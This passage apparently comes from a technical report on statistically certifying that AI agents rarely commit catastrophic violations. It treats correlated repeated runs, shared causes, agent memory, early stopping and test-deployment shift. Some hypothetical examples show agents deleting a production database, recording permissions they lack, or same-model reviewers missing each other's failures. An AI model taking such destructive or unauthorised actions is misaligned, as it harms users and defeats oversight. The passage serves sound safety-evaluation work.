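Kaur compares two hypotheses, a riskier agent and a safer one, instead of a range of values for V. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the agent is the riskier one, divided by its probability if the agent is the safer one. Multiplying the prior odds that the agent is the riskier one by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

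The table uses Kaur's figures for 520 tests, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. The safer agent has half the violation rate of the riskier one.

| Rate of the riskier agent | Violations expected from it | Evidence from a clean record | Evidence from one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 3.8 bits for the safer agent | 2.8 bits for the safer agent |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.38 bits for the safer agent | 0.63 bits for the riskier agent |
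| 0.01% | 0.052 | 0.04 bits for the safer agent | 0.96 bits for the riskier agent |

In the first row, even a single violation favours the safer agent, because the riskier one would probably have committed about five. As the rate falls, a clean record does almost nothing to distinguish the agents, since both would nearly always produce one. A single violation is stronger evidence than a clean record when the riskier agent's expected number of violations in the whole test is below about 0.7.

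A single violation here provides at most one bit of evidence that the agent is the riskier one, because the riskier agent is only twice as likely to commit a violation. If it were 100 times as likely, a violation could provide up to 6.6 bits. Kaur adds that reproducing a violation also settles whether the agent can cause this harm at all, which no clean record can do, however long.

The required evidence follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of deploying the riskier agent divided by the cost of needlessly delaying the safer one, and let O be the prior odds that the agent is the riskier one. Deployment is the better choice once the posterior odds are at most 1/L, so the likelihood ratio has to fall to

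τ = 1/(L × O)

With L = 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01, or 6.6 bits. If the riskier agent's rate is 0.1%, the team needs 9,204 clean runs. This is more than 2,995 partly because the test has to distinguish two agents whose rates differ only by a factor of two. If L stays at 100 but the prior odds are nine to one in favour of the safer agent, about 4,810 runs are enough. If L is a million and the prior odds are even, the team needs about 27,600.

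The severity of the harm and the size of the deployment should also determine which violation rate counts as acceptable. If the team keeps the same two rates, a catastrophe that is 10,000 times worse seems to require only three times as many runs, which is misleading. Over a million runs, even the "safer" agent, at 0.05%, would commit about 500 violations. To have at most a 1% chance of any violation over those runs, an agent would need a rate of about 10^-8. Distinguishing that agent from one that is twice as risky, with L = 100 and even prior odds, takes about 460 million clean runs.

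## Repeated runs of the same task

The calculations so far assume that every run starts with a newly drawn task. But writing a test task, its environment and its scoring takes work, so teams often prepare K tasks and run each one m times. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), for example, includes 50 runs on each of 54 task variants, or 2,700 runs in total.

If 2,700 independent runs contained no violation, the upper limit on the violation probability would be 0.11% at 95% confidence. That limit is not justified when the 2,700 runs come from running 54 tasks 50 times each, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent draws from the full range of tasks. If the agent is dangerous on one task in 100, a random draw of 54 tasks misses all the dangerous ones 58% of the time, however often the team runs each task. The robot tasks also overlap, since 24 of the 54 variants are two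 versions each of 12 tasks.

### What 10,000 clean runs establish

Suppose a team draws 100 tasks at random, runs each 100 times and sees no violation. Each task has its own violation probability, p. The team might want to know the average of p over all tasks, the value of p on one task, or the share of tasks on which p is high. The same results give a different upper limit for each.

**The average rate over tasks**, V, is the chance of a violation on a newly drawn task. If p is the same for every task, outcomes within a task are independent, so all 10,000 runs count and the 95% limit on V is 0.03%. If p is always 0 or 1, every run of a task has the same outcome, so the team has only 100 independent results and the limit is 2.95%.

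The 2.95% limit holds whatever the tasks are like. All m runs of a task are clean with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most 1 − p. Averaged over tasks, the chance of a clean set is therefore at most 1 − V, and the chance that all K sets are clean is at most (1 − V)^K. The limit requires only that the tasks are drawn independently and that nothing, such as a fault in a shared server, links the runs of different tasks.

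If the agent will only ever do these 100 tasks, each equally often, the limit on its average rate is again 0.03%, because for a given average rate, a clean record is most likely when every task has the same p.

**The rate on one task.** If the team picked a task in advance, its 100 clean runs put an upper limit of 2.95% on its p. To get limits that hold for all 100 tasks at once, the team has to split its 5% error probability among them, which raises each limit to 7.3%.

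The upper limit on the share of dangerous tasks depends on how likely a violation must be for a task to count as dangerous. If the threshold is a violation probability of 10% per run, 100 runs almost always expose a dangerous task, and the limit is 2.95%. If the threshold is 1%, a dangerous task can still complete 100 runs without a violation up to 37% of the time, and the limit rises to 4.7%. At a threshold of 0.1%, the limit is 31%.

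Animal-health surveys state these targets separately. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a national survey of 3,000 deer and related animals, 30 from each of 100 sampling units. It gives detection thresholds of 0.1% of all animals, 3% of units and 10% of the animals within a unit, each at 95% confidence. A sample of 3,000 independent animals would support the 0.1% threshold. If the disease affected 10% of the animals in 1% of the units and none elsewhere, the overall rate would also be 0.1%, but a random sample of this design would miss the disease about 38% of the time.

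### The design effect

Outcomes from repeated runs of the same task are usually correlated, but the task doesn't fully determine them. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how strong the correlation is. It is the variance of p across tasks divided by V(1 − V), the total variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. ρ is 0 if every task has the same p and 1 if p is always 0 or 1. If the agent is dangerous on only a small share of tasks, with the same p on each of them and no risk elsewhere, ρ roughly equals that p.

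Correlation within tasks increases the variance of the observed violation rate by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would produce the same variance. For 100 tasks, 100 runs each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9 and the effective sample size is 917. Running each task 1,000 times would raise the effective sample size only to 991, and further repeats could not raise it above K/ρ, which is 1,000 here.

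A certificate depends on the probability of seeing no violations, whereas the design effect describes only the variance of the observed rate. Two sets of tasks can have the same V and ρ but different probabilities of producing no violations. Putting the effective sample size of 917 into the formula for a clean record gives a limit of 0.33%, but Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic and advises against using the effective sample size in a Clopper-Pearson limit, which needs a whole number of independent trials.

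The design-effect approximation can change a result even when events are common. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a store that the agent itself writes to, used 36 facts with ten runs each. With ρ = 0.077, the design effect was only 1.69. Yet for one comparison, the interval based on the design effect included zero, while the interval from resampling whole facts, which the study relied on, did not.

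### The beta-binomial model

To calculate the probability of a clean record directly, the team has to assume something about how p varies across tasks. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which leads to the beta-binomial model. If the first j runs of a task were clean, the chance that the next one is a violation is

V(1 − ρ) / (1 + (j − 1)ρ)

This risk equals V on the first run and falls with each clean run, because a task with several clean runs is probably one of the safer ones. With ρ = 0.1, the risk is half of V by the tenth run and a twelfth of V by the hundredth, so later repeats are weaker tests than earlier ones.

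Multiplying the chances that each run is clean gives the probability of a clean set for one task, and raising that to the power K gives the probability of a clean record:

P(no violations) = [ Π (1 − V(1 − ρ)/(1 + (j − 1)ρ)) ]^K, with the product running from j = 0 to m − 1

The upper limit is the value of V at which this equals β. For ρ = 0.1, the 100 runs of each task are equivalent to about 23 independent runs, and the limit is 0.13%.

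The table gives 95% limits for 100 tasks with 100 clean runs each. The last column shows the range if p can have any distribution with the given ρ.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Limit from effective sample size | Beta-binomial limit | Range over all distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.060% | 0.043% | 0.030% to 0.047% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.033% to 0.30% |
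| 0.5 | 198 | 1.50% | 0.58% | 0.059% to 1.50% |
| 0.9 | 111 | 2.66% | 1.91% | 0.27% to 2.66% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% | 2.95% |

The top of each range comes from agents that are completely safe on most tasks and have the same risk on each of the others. This pattern is plausible for catastrophes, for example if only tasks involving a production database are risky. The beta-binomial limit is too low for such an agent. The effective sample size happens to give a limit close to or above the worst case, so it is the more cautious approximation for a clean record, provided ρ is right.

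### Why a clean record cannot estimate ρ

If no run produces a violation, the observed variance is zero both between and within tasks, so the estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. For any given V above zero, a clean record is also more likely when ρ is higher, so a long clean record is not evidence that outcomes are unrelated.

Resampling fails for the same reason. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of productivity agents, averages the repeats of each task and then resamples whole tasks to get its intervals. This is a sound way to handle clustering when some runs are unsafe. But if every run were safe, every resample would have an unsafe rate of zero, and the interval's upper limit would also be zero.

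The team therefore has to take ρ from somewhere else or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count tasks instead of runs.

### What studies of repeated runs have measured

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under each of two prompts. Across the models, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

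Even unlimited repetition can't reduce the variance of a score below ρ times its single-run value, so it narrows a confidence interval by at most 1 − √ρ. For these models, the median limit was 14% and the highest was 23%. Zhou and colleagues also show that pooling the runs as if they were independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for performance on these 99 problems.

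These were single-turn programming answers, but agents show similar values. Mustahsan and colleagues found ρ between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 0.78 for a Sonnet model on 87 tasks. The model's scores varied between repeats on 25% of those tasks. In a separate campaign on 50 of the same tasks, they varied on 46%, so an estimate of ρ from one campaign may not hold in the next.

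In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) model an evaluation as repeated attempts grouped by task, with tasks grouped by business scenario. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error for performance on new tasks was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025, which is too small by a factor of 2.9. Adding attempts kept lowering the second estimate, even though most of the real uncertainty came from having only 20 tasks.

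In the same study, a Qwen model's average success rate on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62% after further training, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of the tasks. A change that lowers an agent's average violation rate could likewise raise its violation rate on particular tasks.

All of these studies measured ordinary success and failure, and their values of ρ don't apply to catastrophes. If an agent fails half of its runs with ρ = 0.74, and on every task one in 1,000 failures is catastrophic, its catastrophe rate is 0.05% and its ρ for catastrophes is only about 0.0004. An agent that causes a catastrophe every time on one task in 2,000 and never on the others has the same catastrophe rate, but its ρ for catastrophes is 1. In the 100-by-100 design, the limit is about 0.03% for the first agent and 2.95% for the second. The 23% ceiling doesn't apply to catastrophes either,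 because repetition helps much more when ρ is close to zero.

Repeated tests of harmful prompts are more relevant, though they examine single replies rather than agents. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model's safety decision was the same all 20 times for 68% of the prompts and changed at least once for the other 32%. The 32% includes the effect of changing the temperature, and it fell to 27% with a different judge.

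In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts. With three samples per prompt, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures, and a small subset accounted for most of the failures. Some pairs that looked safe after three samples failed later, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 samples. That many samples is suitable for the failure rates in this study, which averaged 14.4% in the three-sample test, but a prompt with a 0.1% failure rate would usually show no failures in 50 samples.

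### Dividing a budget between new tasks and repeats

If adding a new task takes no more resources than repeating an old one, the team should run each task once. The table shows 95% limits on V for different ways of using 10,000 clean runs.

| Design | Limit if ρ = 0.1 (beta-binomial) | Limit with no assumption about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 100 runs each | 0.13% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.043% | 0.30% |
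| 5,000 tasks, 2 runs each | 0.032% | 0.060% |
| 10,000 tasks, 1 run each | 0.030% | 0.030% |

When each task is run only once, the limit no longer depends on ρ. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for average scores. When tasks differ a lot, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

Running each task once also gives a tighter upper bound on the share of dangerous tasks. If a task is dangerous when its violation probability is at least 10%, then 10,000 tasks with one clean run each bound the share at 0.3%, compared with 2.95% for the 100-by-100 design.

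Without an assumption about ρ, certifying V ≤ 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 different tasks. A team could generate them from templates, but Kaur points out that prompts from the same template or family of paraphrases are correlated too. If 3,000 tasks come from 60 templates, the template may determine the outcome, so a cautious team would count them as 60 tasks.

Repeated runs make more sense when each new task is expensive. A survey design in *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* samples nine cattle from each of 62 herds, where herds correspond to tasks and cattle to runs. It needs 62 herds to detect infection present in as few as 5% of herds, and nine cattle per herd because it assumes that 30% of the cattle in an affected herd are infected. Nine herds would be enough if the survey only had to detect infection present in 30% of herds.

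For an agent that might commit violations in 30% of its runs on 1% of tasks, the same reasoning gives 311 tasks with nine runs each, or 2,799 runs in total. Running each task once would take fewer runs (998) but would require 998 different tasks. Repeating runs is cheaper if preparing a task costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a run.

Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of repeats that makes an average score most precise for a given budget. In terms of ρ, it is

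m = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new task / cost of a run )

If a task costs as much as 25 runs, the best number of repeats is about three for ρ = 0.74 and 15 for ρ = 0.1. The formula minimizes variance, so it is only a rough guide for clean records. The formula also requires a value for ρ. A team that has to assume ρ = 1 gains nothing from repeats.

A team could also put most of its repeats on suspicious tasks. Lee (2026) examined a similar strategy in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, for people comparing the outputs of two models. Screening all types of prompt first and then concentrating on the most informative ones helped only when a few types accounted for most of the difference between the models. Catastrophes may well be concentrated in a few types of task, but if the first round produces no violations, the violation count can't show the team which tasks to repeat, though near misses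 might.

### When repeats are still needed

A team needs repeated runs of the same task to bound the violation probability on that task. For the agent described earlier that closes one company's books each month, a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs of that task, and runs of other tasks don't count. The same applies to any short, fixed list of tasks.

Repeats are also the only way to measure how much outcomes vary within a task. If ten violations occur in 10,000 tasks with one run each, the agent may have a 0.1% risk on every task, or it may always fail on one task in 1,000. Rerunning each of the ten tasks 20 times, or 200 runs in total, would usually distinguish these cases. If the violations recur, the team can look for what those tasks have in common. The team should leave the reruns out of the count for V, because it chose those tasks for their bad results.

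A small pilot is enough to estimate ρ for common outcomes. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times, then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, repeat only a random subset of tasks. With five planned runs of each of 880 programming tasks, they estimate the average over all 4,400 runs from 1,100 of them, running every task once and a random 220 a second time. If the pairs of runs rarely disagree, the unobserved runs probably agree with the observed ones too, so the interval around the estimate can be narrower. They prove that running each task only once cannot support this conclusion, because a set of tasks whose runs always agree can produce the same observations as a set whose runs are split. For 15 of 16 model configurations, their interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100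 runs drawn at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

This gain, too, comes from ordinary success rates, and it applies to a fixed list of planned runs rather than new tasks. After 1,100 runs with no violations, the simplest of their formulas for partly repeated tasks gives an upper limit of 0.96%. Drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 planned runs at random and finding no violations gives an upper limit of 0.27% at the same confidence.

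## Shared causes, memory and early stopping

Running each task only once removes the dependence between runs of the same task, but all the runs of a test may still be linked because they share a model version, a prompt, a tool server or a week in which an outside service malfunctioned. Here, a campaign means all the runs a team does under one such set of conditions.

### One cause behind every run

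Suppose a tool fault is present in 1% of campaigns. Every run is a violation when the fault is present, and no run is when it is absent. A run from a randomly chosen campaign then has a 1% chance of being a violation, ten times a limit of 0.1%. But a test of 2,995 runs in one campaign has a 99% chance of finding no violations. If the runs were independent, an agent with a 1% violation rate would pass that test about once in 12 trillion attempts. Extending the campaign to a million runs doesn't help, because the fault is either present in all of them or absent from all of them.

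The clean record shows that this campaign was free of the fault, but the team has only one campaign from which to estimate the share that have the fault. The 95% upper limit on that share is therefore 95%. Ten clean campaigns lower the limit to 25.9%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

The unit of evidence is therefore the independent campaign, rather than the single run, whenever the shared conditions may change between testing and deployment. If the deployed agent keeps exactly the same weights, prompt and tools, any fault in them was also present during testing, and 2,995 clean runs bound the risk in the usual way. If the company hosting the model replaces it, the new model may have a fault that the tested one lacked, so the earlier runs no longer give that bound.

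Few teams can run 299 campaigns. It is usually more practical to keep the conditions the team controls fixed and spread the runs across the conditions it doesn't. Spreading 3,000 runs over 30 days gives 30 draws of a condition that changes independently each day. If all the runs are clean, the upper limit on the share of days when every run would be a violation is 9.5%.

Shared causes also make it unsafe to multiply probabilities. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example that applies to any harm requiring two steps. Suppose a hidden condition, present 1% of the time, makes both steps succeed, and neither succeeds without it. A team that tests each step separately, under fresh conditions each time, finds that each succeeds 1% of the time and might put the chance of the whole harm at 0.01%, when it is actually 1%. Their certificates therefore require a limit on each step's success probability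 after every possible history, and they show that a limit on the average is not enough.

### Several agents on one model

Two copies of the same model share many weaknesses. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents on retail and financial tasks, where the first agent hands its work to the second and fixed code scores both. In 6,000 tasks with two copies of a Mistral model, the first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time.

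Some of this overlap may come from the second agent receiving bad work. But the failures of agents that never saw each other's output were also strongly associated. Replacing the second agent with a different model reduced the overlap to between 74% and 79%.

These were ordinary task failures, and nobody knows whether rare catastrophes overlap as much. If they did, a second copy of the model would be a poor safeguard. Suppose an agent attempts something catastrophic in 1% of runs, and a reviewer running the same model makes the corresponding mistake in 1% of runs. Both would fail in 0.01% of runs if their failures were independent, but in about 0.95% with a 90% overlap.

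Assuming that components fail independently can overstate or understate the risk, depending on the system's design. If every component has to work, overlapping failures make the system safer than the independent calculation suggests, because they affect fewer runs. The system is more dangerous than calculated if one component is meant to catch another's mistakes and their failures overlap.

The simplest remedy is to run the complete system and give each run one verdict. The Clopper-Pearson limit then needs no assumption about how the agents affect each other. Fitting a statistical model of the dependence is riskier. In a simulation by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a standard model matched every failure rate and every pairwise overlap but was wrong about how often three agents failed together. Its nominal 95% limit was correct in 36% of repetitions with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, because the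 extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

### Memory, messages and changing services

An agent with persistent memory may save a note in run 12 that changes what it does in every later run. The note could make the agent safer, for example by recording that a folder holds production data. It could also wrongly record that the agent has permission to do something. Clearing the memory after each run restores independence between runs, but the certificate then covers only an agent that starts each run with an empty memory.

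If customers will use the agent with its memory switched on, the team can treat a whole memory lifetime as one rollout. Suppose the company clears the memory after every 500 tasks. Each test then starts with an empty memory, runs for 500 tasks and gets one verdict. Certifying a limit of 0.1% per lifetime takes 2,995 clean lifetimes, or about 1.5 million tasks. Because that limit covers 500 tasks, the ratio of test tasks to deployed tasks is the same as when testing tasks separately, for the same total risk over a deployment.

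Agents that exchange messages or write to the same database have a similar problem. If 100 copies share a workspace during a test, one copy's mistaken instruction can reach the other 99. The team can give each copy its own workspace, or it can count the group as one rollout if the copies will also work together in use.

Services that change over time are harder to handle because the team can't reset them. A search engine may return different pages from week to week, and a hosted model may behave differently under heavy load. Runs close together in time then face similar conditions, which may have little in common with those of much earlier or later runs.

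### Dependence that fades

If dependence between runs fades with distance, a team can limit its analysis to runs that are far enough apart. Keeping every g-th run out of N leaves about n = N/g runs. Let h(g) be the dependence that remains across the gap, meaning how much knowledge of everything before the gap can change the probabilities of what follows it, averaged over possible pasts. Statisticians call h(g) a β-mixing coefficient, but this β is unrelated to the β of a certificate.

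Replacing the kept runs one at a time with independent runs changes the probability of any result by at most h(g) each time. There are n − 1 replacements, so for an agent with V above ε,

P(all kept runs are clean) ≤ (1 − ε)^n + (n − 1) × h(g)

The argument allows outcomes to depend on each other, but it also requires every run to have the same overall violation probability V. This condition fails if the probability steadily rises or falls across runs.

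For ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence, the team might allow 4% for the first term and 1% for the second. It then needs 3,218 kept runs and an h(g) of at most about three in a million. If h(g) starts at 1 and halves with every run, a gap of 19 is enough, and the whole test takes about 61,000 runs. If it halves only every 100 runs, the gap is 1,830 and the test takes about 5.9 million runs.

When the dependence between runs fades with time rather than with the number of runs, the team can wait between runs instead of doing extra ones. With a gap of one hour, 3,218 runs take 134 days. Waiting does not reduce dependence that comes from an agent's memory, because the memory changes only when the agent works.

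The main difficulty is that nobody knows h(g). Like the correlation between repeats of a task, it can't be estimated from a clean record, and a value estimated from ordinary task failures may not apply to catastrophes. Spacing also doesn't help when a cause lasts for the whole campaign. In the tool-fault example, h(g) is 1.98% however large the gap, so the second term exceeds 5% with only four kept runs.

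According to *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, results for dependent data typically suffer this kind of loss, in proportion to how long the dependence takes to fade. The paper avoids the loss for one class of problems, in which a model learns to predict numbers and is scored by squared error, but that result doesn't apply to counting catastrophes.

### Scenario optimization with dependent runs

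The scenario theorem for tuned agents also requires independent runs. The blocking argument extends to it if the team tunes the agent only on the kept runs. The chance that V exceeds ε is then at most the theorem's binomial sum plus (n − 1) × h(g). With ten settings and a gap large enough to make dependence negligible, certifying a bound of 0.1% takes 15,702 kept runs. If that gap were 19, the team would need about 298,000 runs in total.

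Other results for dependent samples are less useful for rare events. *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization with Dependent Data* (2021) gives a guarantee on the loss on new data from decisions optimized on such samples, but not on the probability of a violation. The guarantee requires that a measure of dependence, summed over all gaps between samples, be finite. Many processes whose dependence decays exponentially meet this condition.

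*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (Lauer, 2023) compares new bounds with an older one that limits the average error of a learned model. The older bound divides the data into blocks, and its effective sample size is the number of runs divided by twice the gap. Its margin shrinks only with the square root of that size, so a margin of 0.1% at 95% confidence would require about 1.5 million effective runs even if no dependence remained.

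Lauer is also wrong to claim that some general scenario bounds hold with no loss for dependent samples, as long as every sample has the same distribution. Suppose every run of the invoice-paying agent contains a fraud, and a team tunes the spending cap on 100,000 copies of a single run. The claimed bound would put the chance of failure on a new run below 0.1%. But the cap depends on only one run, and a new run has an even chance of reaching its first fraud at a lower total than that run did.

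If runs share a constant hidden cause but otherwise don't affect each other, the average chance that the next run is a violation is still at most d/(N + 1), which is a weaker guarantee. The symmetry argument for the scenario theorem, in which each run is equally likely to be the one set aside, requires only that the runs be exchangeable. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) defines samples as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This holds for runs that share a constant hidden cause in this way, as well as for independent draws from one distribution.

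*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) bounds the same average using conformal prediction, a method for setting error limits from exchangeable data. Exchangeability covers the next run of the same campaign but not a run in a new campaign, where the hidden cause is drawn again.

### What a clean record shows without independence

Let p₁ be the chance that the first run is a violation, p₂ the chance that the second is, given everything that happened in the first, and so on. These chances can change in any way as the agent learns, its memory fills up or a service drifts.

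Suppose they are all at least ε, whatever the history. The first run is then clean with probability at most 1 − ε. If it is clean, the second is clean with probability at most 1 − ε, and so on through the record, which gives

P(N clean runs) ≤ (1 − ε)^N

This formula is the same as the one for independent runs, but its proof does not assume independence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same step-by-step argument to bound the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task.

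After 2,995 clean runs, the team can therefore reject, at 95% confidence, the claim that the risk was at least 0.1% on every run. This result is weak by itself, because the risk may have been below 0.1% on only one run. A short extension of the argument bounds the average risk across the runs.

The rule of three holds without independence, as a bound on the average risk over the runs. The proof uses a score that starts at 1. Each clean run divides the score by 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the risk just before that run, and a violation sets it to zero. A clean run has probability 1 − pᵢ, so the score's expected value never rises above 1, and the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. After N clean runs, the score is at least e raised to the sum of the risks, so it would have reached 20 if that sum were 3.0 or more. A procedure that always states, after N clean runs, that the average risk over those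 runs was below 3.0/N is therefore wrong at most 5% of the time.

The result covers only the tested period. Suppose an agent adds to a log file in every run, the disk fills up in run 3,001, and the agent deletes a production database to make space. Its risk was zero for the first 3,000 runs and 100% in the next. The result was correct for the runs it covered but did not apply to run 3,001.

The tool fault is similar. Before the first run the risk is 1%, and if that run is clean, the risk falls to zero for the rest of the campaign. The average risk over the tested period is tiny, but the next campaign starts at 1% again. To conclude anything about future runs, a team has to assume something that connects them to the tested ones, such as identical distributions or a limit on how fast the risk can change.

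### Dependence between the steps of a run

If each rollout gets one verdict, the verdicts are independent as long as the team draws the task, the starting environment and the random events afresh each time and nothing carries over between rollouts. This is true however strongly step 40 of a rollout depends on step 4. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* objects to standard statistical bounds because steps depend on each other, but that dependence doesn't matter when the bound is computed from one verdict per rollout.

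The objection is valid for an agent that never resets. An agent that manages a company's servers continuously for a year has produced one long run, and splitting its log into 365 days doesn't create 365 independent tests. The objection also applies to estimates of the failure rate per step, or of the failure rate of a safety check that operates many times within a run. For such data the paper suggests mixing bounds, e-processes (a form of sequential test), and martingale bounds, which use the same kind of history-based reasoning as the score above.

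### A direct test for serial dependence

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues checked whether the outcome of one task helped predict the outcomes of the next ten. They examined 19 combinations of an agent and an experimental condition, keeping the tasks in the order the agents did them. The strongest correlation between neighbouring outcomes, positive or negative, was 0.055 in magnitude. The largest design effect was 1.148, which widens a confidence interval by about 7%, and many were below 1.

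This is reassuring about short-term dependence between tasks in that setup. But the whole campaign took about four hours on one day, so it could not show changes from day to day or after a model update. The calculation compares each outcome with the average for its own condition, so it would also have missed a fault that raised the failure rate equally throughout. Three conditions used the same pair of agents, and the association between their failures did not change significantly, which is some evidence against a shift during the four hours, though not against one that lasted all day.

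The failures were also common, with each agent failing on more than a third of its tasks in the main experiment. Catastrophes could cluster, for instance during outages of a permission server, without noticeably affecting the correlation of ordinary failures. A team can run this check on its own logs with little effort. A large correlation would be a clear warning, but a small one is weak evidence about the rarest events.

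### Stopping when the result looks good

A team can also invalidate a certificate by deciding when to stop after looking at the results. Suppose it plans to certify a 0.1% bound with 2,995 clean runs. If a violation occurs, it continues to 4,742 runs, where the table for a fixed agent allows one violation. If a second violation occurs by then, it continues to 6,294 runs, where the table allows two. Each row has a 5% error probability by itself. But an agent with V just above 0.1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing by the second check and a 9.4% chance of passing by the third. If the team keeps adding checks, the chance can approach 100%.

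Restarting the count after each violation is worse. An agent with V = 0.1% will eventually produce 2,995 clean runs in a row, after about 19,000 runs on average. A team that reports only the final streak will always end up certifying the agent, even though nobody has changed it. If someone changes the agent between attempts, the problem described earlier for retesting after a fix applies.

Some early stopping is harmless. A team that accepts an agent only if it has no violations can stop testing at the first violation, because the agent has already failed. The team can also check the results after every run, as long as it doesn't certify the agent until it has completed run 2,995.

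A sequential likelihood-ratio test allows the team to continue after a violation and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. The team chooses a target rate v below ε and keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each run, it multiplies the ratio as follows:

- after a clean run, by (1 − v)/(1 − ε), which is slightly above 1
- after a violation, by v/ε, which is below 1

The team certifies V ≤ ε when the ratio reaches 1/β, which is 20 for 95% confidence. For an agent with V above ε, the ratio tends to fall, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/β is at most β. The team can therefore check the ratio after every run. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such ratios as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false.

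The simple test is the special case v = 0, in which one violation reduces the ratio to zero and the ratio reaches 20 after 2,995 runs without a violation. The table compares tests planned for a fixed number of runs with a sequential test that uses v = 0.02%, for ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence.

| Violations | Runs needed if the team fixed this row in advance | Runs needed in the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
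| 0 | 2,995 | 3,743 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5,755 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 7,766 |

The sequential test takes about a quarter more runs, but the team doesn't have to choose in advance how many violations to allow. An agent with V = 0.02% will eventually pass, after about 6,260 runs on average. The fixed test that allows two violations takes 6,294 runs and rejects the same agent 13% of the time.

A poor choice of v makes the test take longer but doesn't affect the error limit. The team can also divide its stake between several values of v. With half on v = 0 and half on v = 0.02%, a clean record passes after 3,269 runs, and a record with one violation passes after 6,620. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked a test of this type on 8,000 simulated sequences from a system exactly at the limit. With a 5% error limit, each of the six betting strategies they tried wrongly certified at most 4.7% of the sequences.

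*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to audits where the tester also chooses what to examine next based on earlier results. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, stopping rules leave Bayesian measures of evidence unaffected only under certain conditions, contrary to common belief, so Bayesian methods do not automatically make early stopping safe.

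Like the history-based bound, the sequential test does not need independent runs, but it does require that an agent it should reject has a risk of at least ε on every run, given the history. A shared cause can break this condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a system that either succeeds every time or fails every time, with equal probability. Its average success rate is 50%, so a test meant to certify rates above 50% should certify it at most 5% of the time. The test instead certifies it half the time, because eight successes are enough to pass.

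They also treat a certificate as permanent once the ratio has reached its threshold. In one check of their software, a system earned its certificate on the 14th task and kept it through 340 consecutive failures. This is correct as a statement about the procedure's error rate, since later failures don't change the fact that the ratio reached its threshold. But a team that sees those failures should withdraw the agent, because it clearly no longer behaves as it did during the first 14 tasks.

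## When test conditions differ from deployment

Even when all the runs are independent, a certificate applies only to the distribution the team sampled. An agent that deletes data whenever it can reach a live database could complete 29,956 runs without a violation in an environment that has no such database, and earn a certificate for ε = 10^-4 at 95% confidence. In deployment, its violation probability could be close to 100%. Kaur points out that a clean test record does not bound the risk in deployment unless the team makes an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions.

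### Correcting the limit

One way to extend a bound from testing to deployment is to assume that no outcome is more than L times as likely in deployment as in testing. An outcome here is a complete rollout, including its task and environment. Violations are a set of these outcomes, so their total probability can grow by a factor of at most L, and a bound of ε in testing becomes Lε in deployment.

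If the agent behaves the same way in the same circumstances, L depends only on the tasks and environments. For example, if 2% of test tasks and 10% of deployed tasks involve a production database, and the tasks within each group are otherwise alike, L is 5. The limit then rises from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000, which covers the worst case, where every violation involves a production database. A team that knows the deployment mix can avoid this increase by drawing test tasks in the same proportions or by reweighting the runs to match.

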